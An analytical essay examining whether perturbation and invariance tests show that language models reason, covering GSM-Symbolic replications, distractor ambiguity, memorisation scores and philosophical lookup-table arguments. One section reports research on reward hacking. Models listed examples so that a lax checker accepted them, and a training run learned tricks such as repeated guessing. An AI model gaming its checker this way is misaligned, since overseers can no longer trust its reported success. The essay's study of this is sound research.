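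They are right about the pupil, and differences in difficulty between questions probably explain why the actual spread was smaller than coin-tossing predicts. But by their standard, a reasoner never slips, and they concede in a footnote that people do slip, though they think very rarely. A model that solves 47 of a question's 50 versions falls short of that standard, but it would be strange to conclude from the three failures that it did not reason in the other 47.

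A better analysis compares each question with its own variants. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and fitted this equation to each:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ × Variant + u

Variant is 0 for an original question and 1 for an altered one, and u adjusts for each template's difficulty. A negative β₁ means that altering a question makes the model less likely to get it right. To see how much β₁ might vary with other questions, they recalculated it on 2,000 random resamples of the templates.

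The change was significant for 8 of the 20 models. With 20 tests at the 5% level, about one would be significant by chance. After Długosz and colleagues corrected for this, only phi-2's change remained significant, a fall from 60.0% to 39.7%.

Their new results also cast doubt on some of the earlier measurements. In GSM-Symbolic's full results, several base models have exactly the same scores on the variants as the versions trained to follow instructions, which is very unlikely unless someone copied the figures from one to the other. Two of the four significant differences in the ICLR Blogposts analysis involve such models. Llama3-8b appeared to improve from 61.0% to 74.6% on the altered questions, but Długosz and colleagues found that it fell from 55.0% to 47.4%. Gemma-7b appeared to lose half its accuracy, but in the rerun it went from 48.0% to 47.7%.

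A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real. In the rerun, 19 of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. That is hard to explain by chance variation in each model separately. However, all 20 models answered the same 100 original problems, and if those happened to be easier than the variants, every model's accuracy would drop.

### Were the new questions harder?

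Some of the altered problems were probably harder than the originals because they used larger numbers. One GSM8K question is about a child with 62 toys, of which 14 are bouncy balls. The template for its altered versions sets the total between 100 and 500 and the number of bouncy balls between 85 and 200, so it can never produce the original question. The ICLR Blogposts analysis estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would do all three calculations correctly 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the originals. This 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost overall, but it comes from a single template. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was under one point.

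Długosz and colleagues compared the integers in the two sets of questions across all the templates. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, was 0.12, so for some cut-off, the share of numbers below it is 12 percentage points smaller in the variants. They then scored each question for the size of its numbers by adding up the numbers' base-10 logarithms. The kiwi problem, with 44 and 58, scores about 3.4. With 440 and 580 it would score about 5.4. When they added this score to their equation, the effect of altering the questions was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

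They also tried four new prompt formats. In two of them, the model writes a short Python program and a computer does the arithmetic. With the simpler of these two, Phi-2, which had lost 20 points, scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants. It had apparently been setting up the altered problems about as well as the originals but getting the arithmetic wrong. Five of the eight models showed no significant effect under any of the new formats.

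Some drops remain unexplained. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, a model trained for mathematics, lost accuracy only with the original prompt, and large numbers did not account for the loss. The only explanation Długosz and colleagues could find was that these two models were repeating patterns from their training data, although they admit that extreme sensitivity to formatting might produce the same results. All the models they tested have fewer than 30 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier.

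Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple had also considered arithmetic. They extracted the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. This small difference grows when a solution has several equations. If it needs four, all four are right about 95.7% of the time on GSM8K and 93.4% on the new versions, a drop of 2.3 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues measured the model's total drop as 7.9 points, and Długosz and colleagues measured it as 3.4.

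Arithmetic errors alone can't explain the results for longer questions, though. With two extra clauses, Gemma2-9b-it still got 97.1% of its equations right. At that rate, seven equations would all be right about 81% of the time, but the model solved only 41.8% of the questions.

The ICLR Blogposts analysis points out that accuracy should fall exponentially as steps are added, even for a model that sets up every problem correctly, so each new clause would multiply accuracy by roughly the same factor. For Gemma2-9b-it, the decline instead sped up, as Mirzadeh and colleagues said, with the factor falling from 0.94 for the step up to the standard questions to 0.86 for the first extra clause and 0.61 for the second.

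This still doesn't show that the model was matching patterns. The clauses are not equally hard, since a discount that applies only above $10 requires the solver to finish one calculation before deciding whether to do another. People also do worse on longer problems. o1-preview scored higher on the longer questions (95.4% and 94.0%) than on the standard ones (92.7%), so whatever limited the smaller models did not limit all language models, even in 2024. The best evidence here for the Apple team's view is that when they trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one extra clause, it got slightly better at new questions of that length but worse at questions with two extra clauses. A model that had learned a general method for handling clauses should have improved at both.

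Altering a number can also make a problem unanswerable. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) found a GSM-Symbolic question in which Andre catches 6 cods and sells them for €2 per kilogram. The first weighs 54 kg, the second 46 kg and the last 23 kg, and the task is to work out how much he will earn from selling them all. The template gives three weights but lets the number of fish vary. With three fish the answer is €246, but with six there is no way to work it out because three of the weights are missing.

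### Why mention the small kiwis?

None of these statistical objections explains the distractor results. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, a drop far too large to be noise, and the added remarks did not make the arithmetic harder. But the answer counts as wrong only if the remark is irrelevant, which is less clear than it seems.

The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people in conversation assume what they are told is relevant. Suppose someone says that Oliver picked 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and 88 on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average", and then asks how many he has. A listener may wonder why the speaker mentioned the small ones. One sensible guess is that they don't count, perhaps because Oliver can't sell them. School problems encourage this guess, since they rarely include a number that pupils don't need. The literal answer is still 190, but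 someone who answers 185 may have reasoned about what the questioner meant, beyond what the text says.

The Apple team's other examples vary in how ambiguous they are. In one, the question is how much more ten loaves at $9 each cost than ten muffins at $3 each "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer is $60, because donated items still cost money. Both o1 models subtracted the donations and answered $39. Their reading is understandable, because the word "if" makes the donation look like a condition on the question. In another, Liam buys supplies at current prices, and the question is what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. No reasonable reading supports that, since the problem gives current prices and asks for the current total.

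So the answers marked wrong on GSM-NoOp may include both real mistakes and defensible interpretations, and the size of the drop depends on the proportion of each. Apple has not released the dataset, so outsiders cannot check that proportion. A replication in March 2026 therefore used new distractors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, and 945 were usable. On this set, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as the Apple team had reported for models in 2024.

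The replicators then had GPT-5.5 judge whether each of the 945 remarks was truly irrelevant, and it kept only 117. For example, it kept a remark about a discount for buying 50 or more anchors in a question about a smaller order. It rejected a remark that some three-point baskets had later turned out to be two-pointers, which plausibly changes the score. On the 117 remaining questions, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

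The replicators tested the version of GPT-4o that was current when the Apple paper came out, so progress since 2024 can't explain why it did so much better on the 117 questions. If it had been turning every statement into a calculation, it would also have failed when the statement was plainly irrelevant.

The replication has weaknesses, however. With 117 questions and an accuracy of 95%, the standard error is about 2 points, so a real drop of 3 or 4 points could easily go unnoticed, though a 30-point drop could not. The auditors also differed in how many questions they kept: GPT-5.5 kept 12%, while Claude Opus, the second auditor, kept 36%. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If that figure refers to decisions to keep or reject a question, they agreed on about 73% of the questions, compared with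 about 61% expected by chance. Even so, the drops were indistinguishable from zero under either auditor.

A more serious problem is that language models decided which questions were ambiguous. GPT-5.5 may call a remark ambiguous because it tends to use such remarks in its own calculations, and other models probably do too. Filtering would then remove the questions that models get wrong, whether or not a careful person would find them unclear. Human auditors could settle this, as could a question that keeps the suspicious wording but removes the ambiguity, such as "five of them were a bit smaller than average, but he kept them all". A model that subtracts whenever it reads "five of them" would still answer 185, while one that had subtracted only because the meaning was unclear would answer 190.

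An experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple also counts against ambiguity as the whole explanation. They put eight solved problems in the prompt, each containing an irrelevant remark that the solution ignored. If the models had been using such remarks only because the problems were ambiguous, these examples should have taught them to ignore the remarks. Llama-3-8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. These small models either had trouble ignoring the remarks or could not learn from the examples, and neither failure can be explained as a sensible guess about what the questioner intended.

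GSM-Symbolic also reports an experiment in which models first saw eight solved versions of the question they were about to be asked, all without the irrelevant remark. In most cases this did not restore performance. That is perhaps less surprising than the paper suggests, because someone who sees the same problem eight times, and then a ninth time with a remark added, has more reason to think the remark matters.

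### Newer tests of the same kind

Singh and colleagues went back to the 100 questions with newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They tested 14 models or settings, with at least five runs per question. Language models rewrote each question's story but kept its numbers and answer, so a story about bacteria infecting people might become one about a spreading rumour. Human annotators checked every item in the final sets. Simple paraphrases lowered average accuracy by 1.2 points, and no single model did significantly worse. The Apple team's new names and numbers lowered it by 2.4 points, and the drop was significant for 7 of the 14.

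The drop on the rewritten stories depends heavily on which questions were kept. Three other models first attempted every candidate question, and a filter then removed some or all of those that all three solved.

| Questions kept | Rewritten GSM8K | Rewritten GSM-Symbolic | Rewritten GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.3 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Medium filter | 4.0 | 8.3 | 13.5 |
| Strictest filter | 12.0 | 26.2 | 27.7 |

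The figures are average drops in accuracy from the original questions, in percentage points. GSM-Plus is an older set that already includes distractors and changed calculations. The drop of about 28% in the paper's abstract comes from the strictest filter.

A filter like this lowers scores even if rewriting the questions does no harm. Suppose a model gets 98% of 90 easy questions right and 60% of 10 hard ones, for an average of 94.2%. If we keep only the hard questions, its score falls to 60%, even though their wording hasn't changed. Singh and colleagues filtered the rewritten questions but not the originals, so the unfiltered figures make the fairer comparison. In those figures, a new story lowers these models' scores by about 2 points, or 4 if the names and numbers change as well.

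The filter may also select for unclear questions, since models tend to disagree on those. Singh and colleagues give an example of a rewrite that is harder for models. In one version, Arjun goes to a store with $1,100, buys 4 crackers at $0.25 and some pretzels at $1, and has $11 left, so he bought 1,088 pretzels. In the other, Priya "spent $1100" on 4 fruit baskets at 25 cents and some vegetable baskets at 100 cents, "ending up with 1% of her money as change". To get 1,088 again, we have to assume that she brought $1,100 with her. If she spent $1,100, as written, she bought 1,099 vegetable baskets.

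They also rewrote questions from outside mathematics, and one of their examples has no correct option. It asks what period covers both a restaurant's happy hour, from 2 pm to 5 pm, and its dinner service, from 5 pm to 10 pm. The answer marked correct is 2 pm to 8 pm. Two models lost about 5 points on the set containing this question but nothing on a set of questions about tables from late 2025. Singh and colleagues suggest that the older questions had leaked into training data, which is possible, but faulty rewrites could also have contributed.

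Extra reasoning barely reduced the accuracy drop for one of the models, GPT-5.1. With the medium filter, it lost 4.7 points on the rewritten GSM8K questions at its minimal reasoning setting and 4.5 at its medium setting. That would make sense if part of the drop came from unclear wording in the questions, because longer reasoning doesn't reveal what an unclear sentence was meant to say.

Another test built on the same 100 questions, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, makes each kind of change in five steps of increasing severity. Language models screened the 4,473 altered questions, without human checks. Accuracy for each kind of change is weighted towards the questions whose text changed most. With irrelevant sentences added, o4-mini scored 97%, compared with 98% on the unaltered questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 94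 to 95%. GPT-4o-mini fell from 89% to 68%. Phi4-mini, the weakest of the four, stayed at about 72 to 73%, so the ability to ignore distractions is partly separate from skill at mathematics.

The same test includes unanswerable questions. All four models noticed missing essential information in 92 to 95% of cases. But when a question had an impossible premise, the three commercial models objected only 7 or 8% of the time and otherwise did the calculation. The prompt asked for a numerical answer, which may have discouraged objections, though the models still pointed out missing information. Calculating an answer despite an impossible premise is over-invariance, and it deserves more attention than most of the drops above.

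InvariantBench goes beyond arithmetic, with 16 kinds of task. Wasi and colleagues tested 15 models and found that the smaller ones lost more than 10 points when a problem appeared in an equivalent form, far more than the strong ones. People were almost perfectly consistent across the forms, so the forms can't have been very ambiguous to them. The distractor tests need a similar check with people.

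### How much of a model's success does a drop put in doubt?

Suppose a share m of a model's correct answers depend on a feature of the original questions and become wrong when that feature changes, while the rest stay correct. Accuracy then falls from A to A(1 − m). The 14 models in the GSM-SEM study lost about 2.4% of their correct answers when the names and numbers changed, so m is about 0.024, meaning that roughly one correct answer in forty depended on the original names and numbers. The true share could be somewhat higher, because some wrong answers become right and offset part of the loss.

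A drop this small doesn't show how the model reached the other thirty-nine answers, which may come from reasoning or from a flexible template. To conclude that models do not reason, we would also have to assume that a model uses one method for everything, so that a single failure shows how it produces all its answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues come close to assuming this with their "true reasoner". But the results fit at least as well with a mixture of methods, where a few answers come from memory and most from something more general.

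The meaning of a larger drop depends on what was changed. Changing names is the cleanest test, and it also produced the smallest drops in accuracy. A drop after the numbers are changed could come from recall or from bad arithmetic, and a tester can separate the two by giving the model a calculator. Adding clauses tests how long a problem the model can handle, which is useful to know but concerns the extent of an ability rather than whether the model has it. A large drop after adding a remark meant to be irrelevant shows that the model and the question writer disagreed about what was relevant. Until people have checked whether those remarks really are irrelevant, we can't say how often the model was at fault.

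Individual answers can reveal more than averages. In one GSM8K question, 6 litres spill from 15 litres of peach drink that is four-sixths water, and the rest is mixed with grape drink. The correct answer, the amount of water in the mixture, is 14 litres. While checking their rewrites, Singh and colleagues found one that had accidentally changed the peach drink to 60% water, which makes the answer 13.4 if the spill is pure peach drink. Llama 4 Maverick still answered 14. It multiplied the remaining 9 litres by 2/3, which equals the original four-sixths but appears nowhere in the rewritten question. The model had almost certainly seen the original in training and was using it here, which a fall in average accuracy could not have shown.

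## When does an invariance test expose a shortcut?

When a model gets an altered word problem wrong, the alteration may have made the problem harder, the new wording may be unclear, or the model may have made a random error on its second attempt. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) introduces Isomorphic Perturbation Testing, which avoids all three difficulties. This test is probably the strongest case for using invariance as a criterion.

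### Renaming the trains

The tasks come from SLR-Bench, a benchmark that Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SLR*. A model reads facts about some trains and their cars, such as each car's colour and length, and sees which trains are eastbound and which are westbound. It then has to write a rule in the programming language Prolog that separates the two groups. In a very simple task, train0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train1 has a blue car and is westbound. A model could answer with a rule:

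`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).`

This means that any train T is eastbound if it has a car C and C is red. The model could also answer with a list, which here has only one entry:

`eastbound(train0).`

Both answers give the right labels for these two trains, so a checker that tests only the labels accepts both. Helff and colleagues call this extensional verification. They then rename the trains t1 and t2 and rename the cars, but keep the colours the same. The rule still picks out t1, because t1 has a red car. The list fails because it covers only train0, and no train now has that name.

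To define a shortcut formally, let B be the background facts, E⁺ the labels that should follow and E⁻ the labels that should not. An answer H solves the task if B and H together imply everything in E⁺ and nothing in E⁻. Let Φ be a one-to-one renaming of the trains and cars. H is a *reward shortcut* with respect to the task and Φ if it solves the original task but not the renamed one.

### Why one renaming is enough

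Renaming provably leaves the task the same. If we replace every name consistently in a valid derivation, we get another valid derivation, so for any label e,

B and H imply e if and only if Φ(B) and Φ(H) imply Φ(e).

A rule that mentions no particular train or car is unchanged by the renaming, so Φ(H) = H. If it passes the first check, it must pass the second. A bare list always fails if the names are new. If Φ only shuffled the old names, a list could still pass whenever the eastbound trains swapped names among themselves.

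The model also answers only once, instead of solving each version separately as in GSM-Symbolic. A program applies both checks to the same written rule, which removes random variation between attempts and any difference in difficulty.

Finally, the test has a specific alternative explanation to rule out. An accepted answer passes with probability 1 if it states a pattern and 0 if it only lists the examples, so in the Bayesian terms used earlier, a single result is enough to tell which kind of answer it is. No number of name changes could separate the competing explanations this way in the kiwi problem.

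An invariance test can therefore reliably expose a shortcut when the change provably preserves the task, nothing else differs between the two checks, and relying on the suspected shortcut would cause a failure. Even then, a failure shows only that the answer depends on a name somewhere. The rule "Eastbound if it has a red car, or if it is train7" mostly states a pattern, but it fails just as a complete list of train names does.

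### Which models wrote lists?

Helff and colleagues suspected reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts many problems, a program checks each answer, and training makes the rewarded kinds of answer more likely. If the program accepts lists as answers, this training can make the model more likely to produce them.

They gave each model 1,000 tasks on 20 levels of difficulty. The table shows a selection of the results.

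| Model | Hardest 250 tasks solved with a rule that survived renaming | Shortcuts in the hardest 250 | Shortcuts in all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 7% | 0 | 0 |
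| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

(For GPT-5-mini at high effort, the counts for the separate levels add up to 83, not 84.)

Scores depend heavily on the choice of checker. One that accepted lists would have given GPT-5-nano about 77% on the hardest tasks, compared with GPT-5's 50%.

None of the models without this kind of training produced a shortcut. Lack of ability doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Ministral-3 14B solves about as many tasks as GPT-5-nano and wrote no lists. However, about half of Ministral's answers were not valid Prolog, so it had fewer chances to produce a shortcut that worked. The training also doesn't always lead to lists. OLMo-3 32B and a smaller OLMo-3 model both had it and produced none, while OLMo-3.1, which had more of it, produced 13. Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models.

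Shortcuts were much more common on hard tasks, with 40 on the first ten levels and 458 on the last ten. GPT-5-nano accounts for 37 of the 40 and 331 of the 458, but the contrast remains without it. Shortcuts also became more common as GPT-5-mini reasoned for longer. Helff and colleagues suggest that the extra computation may go partly into finding ways around the checker, but longer reasoning added more proper solutions than shortcuts. Between low and high effort, the number of tasks that GPT-5-mini solved with a proper rule rose by roughly 250, while the number of shortcuts rose by 84.

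The best evidence about what causes shortcuts comes from a training experiment by Helff and colleagues. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps, changing only the checker that gave the reward. One checker applied the rule using the original labels, and the other applied it after renaming. With the first checker, the rewards under both checks rose together until around step 250, then separated, ending about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. Because only the checker differed, this is good evidence that a lax checker can cause shortcuts, although they tested only one small model.

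### A list does not show that the model could not find the rule

Helff and colleagues conclude that the lists are a way of exploiting the reward, not a failure of understanding. Their training experiment supports the claim about reward better than the claim about understanding. At high effort, GPT-5-mini solved 44% of the hardest tasks with a rule, listed the examples in 24%, and failed the other 32%. It may have written lists on tasks where it could not find a rule, which would explain why lists cluster on the hardest levels. Or it may have learned that a list is enough and stopped looking for a rule, and the test gives the same result in either case.

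A shortcut in the output therefore doesn't show that the model can't induce the rule. Some exam candidates who know how to derive a formula will still copy it down if copying earns full marks. To test for ability, a tester could repeat the tasks and tell the model that a program will rename the trains before checking its answer. If the model then wrote correct rules, its earlier lists would reflect how it interpreted the task, or what training had rewarded. If it still failed, we would have better evidence that it can't induce the rules.

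GPT-5 once wrote a shortcut in the form of a rule, saying that a train is eastbound if it contains car0_1, or another named car, and so on up to car10_1. The model may only have been following the formatting instructions, since the SLR-Bench prompt asks for a rule of the form `eastbound(Train) :- Body.`, and a plain list of trains doesn't have that form. This explanation is simpler than that of Helff and colleagues, who take the answer as a sign of pressure to conceal the trick.

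### Rules that survive renaming and still miss the pattern

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. In the two-train example, "eastbound if it has a car that isn't blue" and "eastbound if it has a red car" both pass the renaming test. The rules classify a train with a single green car differently, so a tester needs a new train to tell them apart.

A model can also list the examples by describing each one instead of naming it. It could write that a train is eastbound if its first car is short and red, or if its third car is long and white with a railing, and so on, with one description for each eastbound train. This answer passes both checks if no westbound train fits any of the descriptions, but it may be useless for classifying a new train.

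Batzoglou (2026), in *INDUCTION*, found many answers of this kind in a related benchmark. A model sees several small collections of objects with properties and relations, and must write one logical formula that picks out the labelled objects in all of them. The formula can't contain names, so any correct answer stays correct when the objects are renamed. But models often split the problem into cases that fit accidental features of the examples. In one version of the task, which hides some of the facts, GPT-5.4 gave a valid formula 93.5% of the time, but only 64.0% of its answers were both valid and reasonably close in length to the intended formula. On new collections, compact formulas did far better than bloated ones.

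Length is only a sign that a formula fits the examples by accident, so shortening the formula doesn't usually turn it into the right concept. In *Hypothesis Frontier* (2026), Batzoglou used a program to shorten valid formulas without changing their predictions on the examples. Most of the shortened formulas behaved the same on new collections as the originals.

Batzoglou's method of choosing examples addresses this problem more directly. The generator for the fully observed tasks keeps about 1,500 rival formulas, including simple shortcuts and near misses, and accepts a new collection as an example only if it rules out at least one remaining rival. More than one formula may still remain.

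### Measuring memorisation with knights and knaves

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses perturbation differently, to measure how much a model relies on memory. Its puzzles are set on an island where everyone is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Suppose Zoey says, "Oliver is not a knight," and Oliver says, "I am a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave." If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, but then his statement would be true, which is impossible. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

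Now suppose that only Zoey's statement changes, to "Oliver is a knight or I am a knight." If Oliver were a knight, Zoey would have to be a knave, yet her statement would be true. So both are knaves, and a model that repeats the old solution gets Oliver wrong. Xie and colleagues built their program so that every change of this kind alters the correct answer.

They define a memorisation score as

accuracy × (1 − consistency),

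where consistency is the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 40 of those 90 after the change, its consistency is about 0.44 and its score is 0.9 × 0.56, or about 0.5. A low score is a good sign only if accuracy is high, because a model that solves nothing also scores zero.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, then measured the score on those same puzzles. It reached about 0.5 on puzzles with eight people. When they redefined knights as liars, Llama3-8B's score was about 0.8, and the models got almost none of the changed puzzles right. They suggest that the models may associate knights with honesty. If so, this last result reflects that association as much as memory of particular puzzles.

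The score doesn't measure memorisation as cleanly as renaming detects lists. A changed puzzle has a similar difficulty but a different solution, so the model has to attempt it from scratch. A solver with no memory that gets each puzzle right independently with probability q would score q(1 − q), which can be as high as 0.25. The score of 0.5 is too high to explain this way, and scores were generally higher on training puzzles than on new ones, so memory probably did contribute. Xie and colleagues could compare training puzzles with new ones only because they had chosen the training puzzles themselves, which outsiders testing a commercial model can't do.

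### Can memorising and generalising grow together?

The more training puzzles the models memorised, the better they became at new ones. Training on puzzles with one number of people generally helped them solve puzzles with other numbers of people. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no worked steps, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from nearly none. There are about 10²⁴ different eight-person puzzles of this type, so it could not have stored the answers to more than a tiny fraction of them.

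Llama3-8B's solutions to the training puzzles also became more consistent while its memorisation score rose. The formula for the score allows both. Suppose a model at first solves 30 of 100 puzzles, 10 of them consistently, and later solves 90, 40 of them consistently. The inconsistent share of its solutions falls from 67% to 56%, while the score rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The model now relies on memory for more puzzles, but there are also more puzzles that it still solves after they are changed. In the version they published in December 2025, Xie and colleagues added a second family of logic puzzles, Zebra puzzles, and reached the same conclusion.

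Later studies suggest that the two can grow together but don't have to. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025), from a different team, used the same score to compare two ways of training a 7-billion-parameter model on these puzzles. Training the model to imitate its own shortest correct answers raised the score quickly but improved accuracy on new puzzles only slightly. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy much further and hardly changed the score. Accuracy on eight-person puzzles rose from 1% to 67%, even though the model had trained on puzzles with three to seven people. Reinforcement learning encouraged models to list examples in the train tasks but to generalise here, perhaps because each puzzle has exactly one solution and listing the examples is not an option. Even so, the team had to revise its reward rules after the model learned tricks such as guessing repeatedly.

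Whether a model memorises or generalises depends on more than whether it was trained by imitation or reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons often used small models, uneven data or training examples without long worked solutions. Imitation seemed to produce some generalisation in Helff and colleagues' earlier work on SLR-Bench. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate correct rules about trains, and its accuracy on similar tasks about houses, with a different vocabulary, rose from 10.3% to 42.3%.

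*Memory Dial* (2026) describes a training method with a setting that increases memorisation, and reports that turning it up made GPT-2 Small more accurate on questions it had seen but left its accuracy on unseen questions flat. *MatheMagic* (2025) found that a model trained on eight kinds of altered mathematics task did not carry the skill over to a ninth, and attributes the model's gains to superficial patterns. By contrast, *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) found that models that had memorised a set of facts more thoroughly could also use them better with new prompts.

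Du, Mondorf and colleagues' *Reason to Rote* (2025) shows most clearly why a memorised answer tells us little about what else a model can do. They trained a small model on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers and deliberately gave 5% of them wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 instead of 5485. Early in training, the model gave the correct answers to nearly all of these, which it had never seen. It then memorised the wrong answers, but still added new pairs of numbers almost perfectly. A tester who tried only the sums with memorised wrong answers would have concluded that the model could not add.

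## Can a system pass invariance tests without reasoning?

Testers can miss an ability a model has, and they can also credit a system with reasoning when something much simpler produced its answers. The philosopher Ned Block gives the most extreme example of the second error in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

### A machine that looks up every reply

Block argues against a refined version of the Turing test. In the original, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the refined version, there is no judge, and a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

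English has a finite number of words, and people can type only so many in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagines that a team of programmers lists every one in which the second speaker's replies are sensible, perhaps by writing down what his Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores the list. When someone types sentence A, it finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the person answers with C, it looks for conversations that begin A, B, C, and so on. The machine meets the definition for conversations of up to an hour, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

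The machine would also pass any invariance test that fits into an hour. If someone asks about Oliver's kiwis in fifty wordings, the programmers have already written the answer 190 for each one, and 193 for the versions where he picks 45 on Friday. So the machine is a counterexample to the claim that passing is sufficient for reasoning, even if the test also checks sensitivity.

Block partly agrees that the programmers did the reasoning and the machine only passes it on. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. But he says the machine would be just as unintelligent if its list had come about by a cosmic accident, with no programmers. He thinks its processing is too simple, and concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

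*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour matters, not its inner processes. That may be right about conversation, but it is hard to see how it could work for arithmetic. A table of correct sums gives the same answers as a perfect adder for every sum it contains, so no question within its range could distinguish the two.

### Why nobody can build the table

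In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque examined a simpler table. A person who cannot add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person uses the first number to choose a chapter, the second to choose a section, and so on, then copies out the sum printed there. Nobody would call this adding. But Book A needs 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, which Levesque puts at about 10¹⁰⁰.

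Book B is a pamphlet with a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and four short procedures for working through the columns from the right, carrying as needed. Levesque argues that someone who follows it really is adding, even if they have never heard of addition and don't know that the symbols stand for numbers.

Book A and Book B both use tables, so the use of a table alone doesn't explain the difference between them. In Book C, the person has a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, and uses it repeatedly to get through the list of twenty. The device needs 10²⁰ entries, about the limit of what Levesque thought anyone could build. Levesque counts this procedure as adding in base 10¹⁰, with a very large table of basic sums. Book A can't be extended to handle even a list of twenty-one numbers, while Book B would need perhaps one more page.

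Block anticipated the objection about size. He estimated that his own machine might need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, but replied that a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition, even if nobody could build it. This seems right, and it counts against anyone who *defines* reasoning as invariance. They could add that the system must not use an impossibly large table, but Block points out that the definition would then refer to inner processing, as he argued it must.

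Levesque's argument does help people who use invariance only as evidence of what an actual system is doing. A table with 10²⁰ of the 10²⁰⁰ sums would have a 10⁻¹⁸⁰ chance of containing the answer to a randomly chosen list, so a single correct answer to a random list rules out the table in practice.

Most perturbation tests are far smaller than this. If the numbers for Friday and Saturday each run from 1 to 100, the kiwi problem has 10,000 numerical versions, and a phone could store all the answers. A system doesn't even need to store them. The total is always three times Friday's number plus Saturday's, so a program can pick out the first two numbers in the text and compute

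3 × 44 + 58 = 190.

This program handles any names and numbers of any size, and it calculates each answer afresh. But it never works out that Sunday's number depends on Friday's, because the person who wrote the formula already did that. If "twice" in the question is changed to "half", the program still answers 190, when the correct answer is 124. Levesque's argument shows that something must operate on the numbers, and in the Summation Room it is fair to call that addition, but the argument doesn't show that the system worked out which operations the problem required.

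Levesque also argues that conversation must be harder to fake than addition, since the range of possible inputs is much more complex. He was answering the philosopher John Searle, who imagined himself conversing in Chinese by following a rule book without understanding a word. Levesque is probably right that no lookup table could hold such a conversation. But many procedures are more sophisticated than a table and still fall short of full understanding, and he admits he can only guess at what a book for Chinese would contain.

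### Do calculators and theorem provers reason?

A pocket calculator correctly adds any numbers that fit on its display, without a table of all the sums it can do. When one of the numbers changes, it changes its answer correctly. On typed sums of that size, it passes the strict test perfectly.

A theorem prover is a program that looks for a proof of a statement from given premises. To prove that the streets are wet, one common kind assumes that they are dry. From this and "if it rained, the streets are wet", the prover derives that it did not rain, which contradicts the premise that it rained. Renaming "it rained" to "p17" changes nothing, but if someone deletes the premise that it rained, the prover no longer finds a proof. Reordering the premises may change how long the search takes, so a prover with a time limit can miss a proof, but a correctly built prover will not accept an invalid one.

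People disagree about whether either machine reasons, and the accounts of reasoning introduced earlier disagree too.

| Account of reasoning | Calculator | Theorem prover |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence and Maasch: applying rules exactly | Yes | Yes |
| Nwadike and colleagues: a search whose steps vary with the problem | Hardly, since its routine is fixed | Yes |
| Mirzadeh and colleagues: logical steps towards a novel goal | Only if a new sum counts as a novel goal | Yes |
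| Boghossian: drawing a conclusion because one takes the premises to support it | No | Probably not |

Two people can agree about every answer a calculator would give and still disagree about whether it reasons. This means they are not defining reasoning as invariance, even if they say they are when discussing language models.

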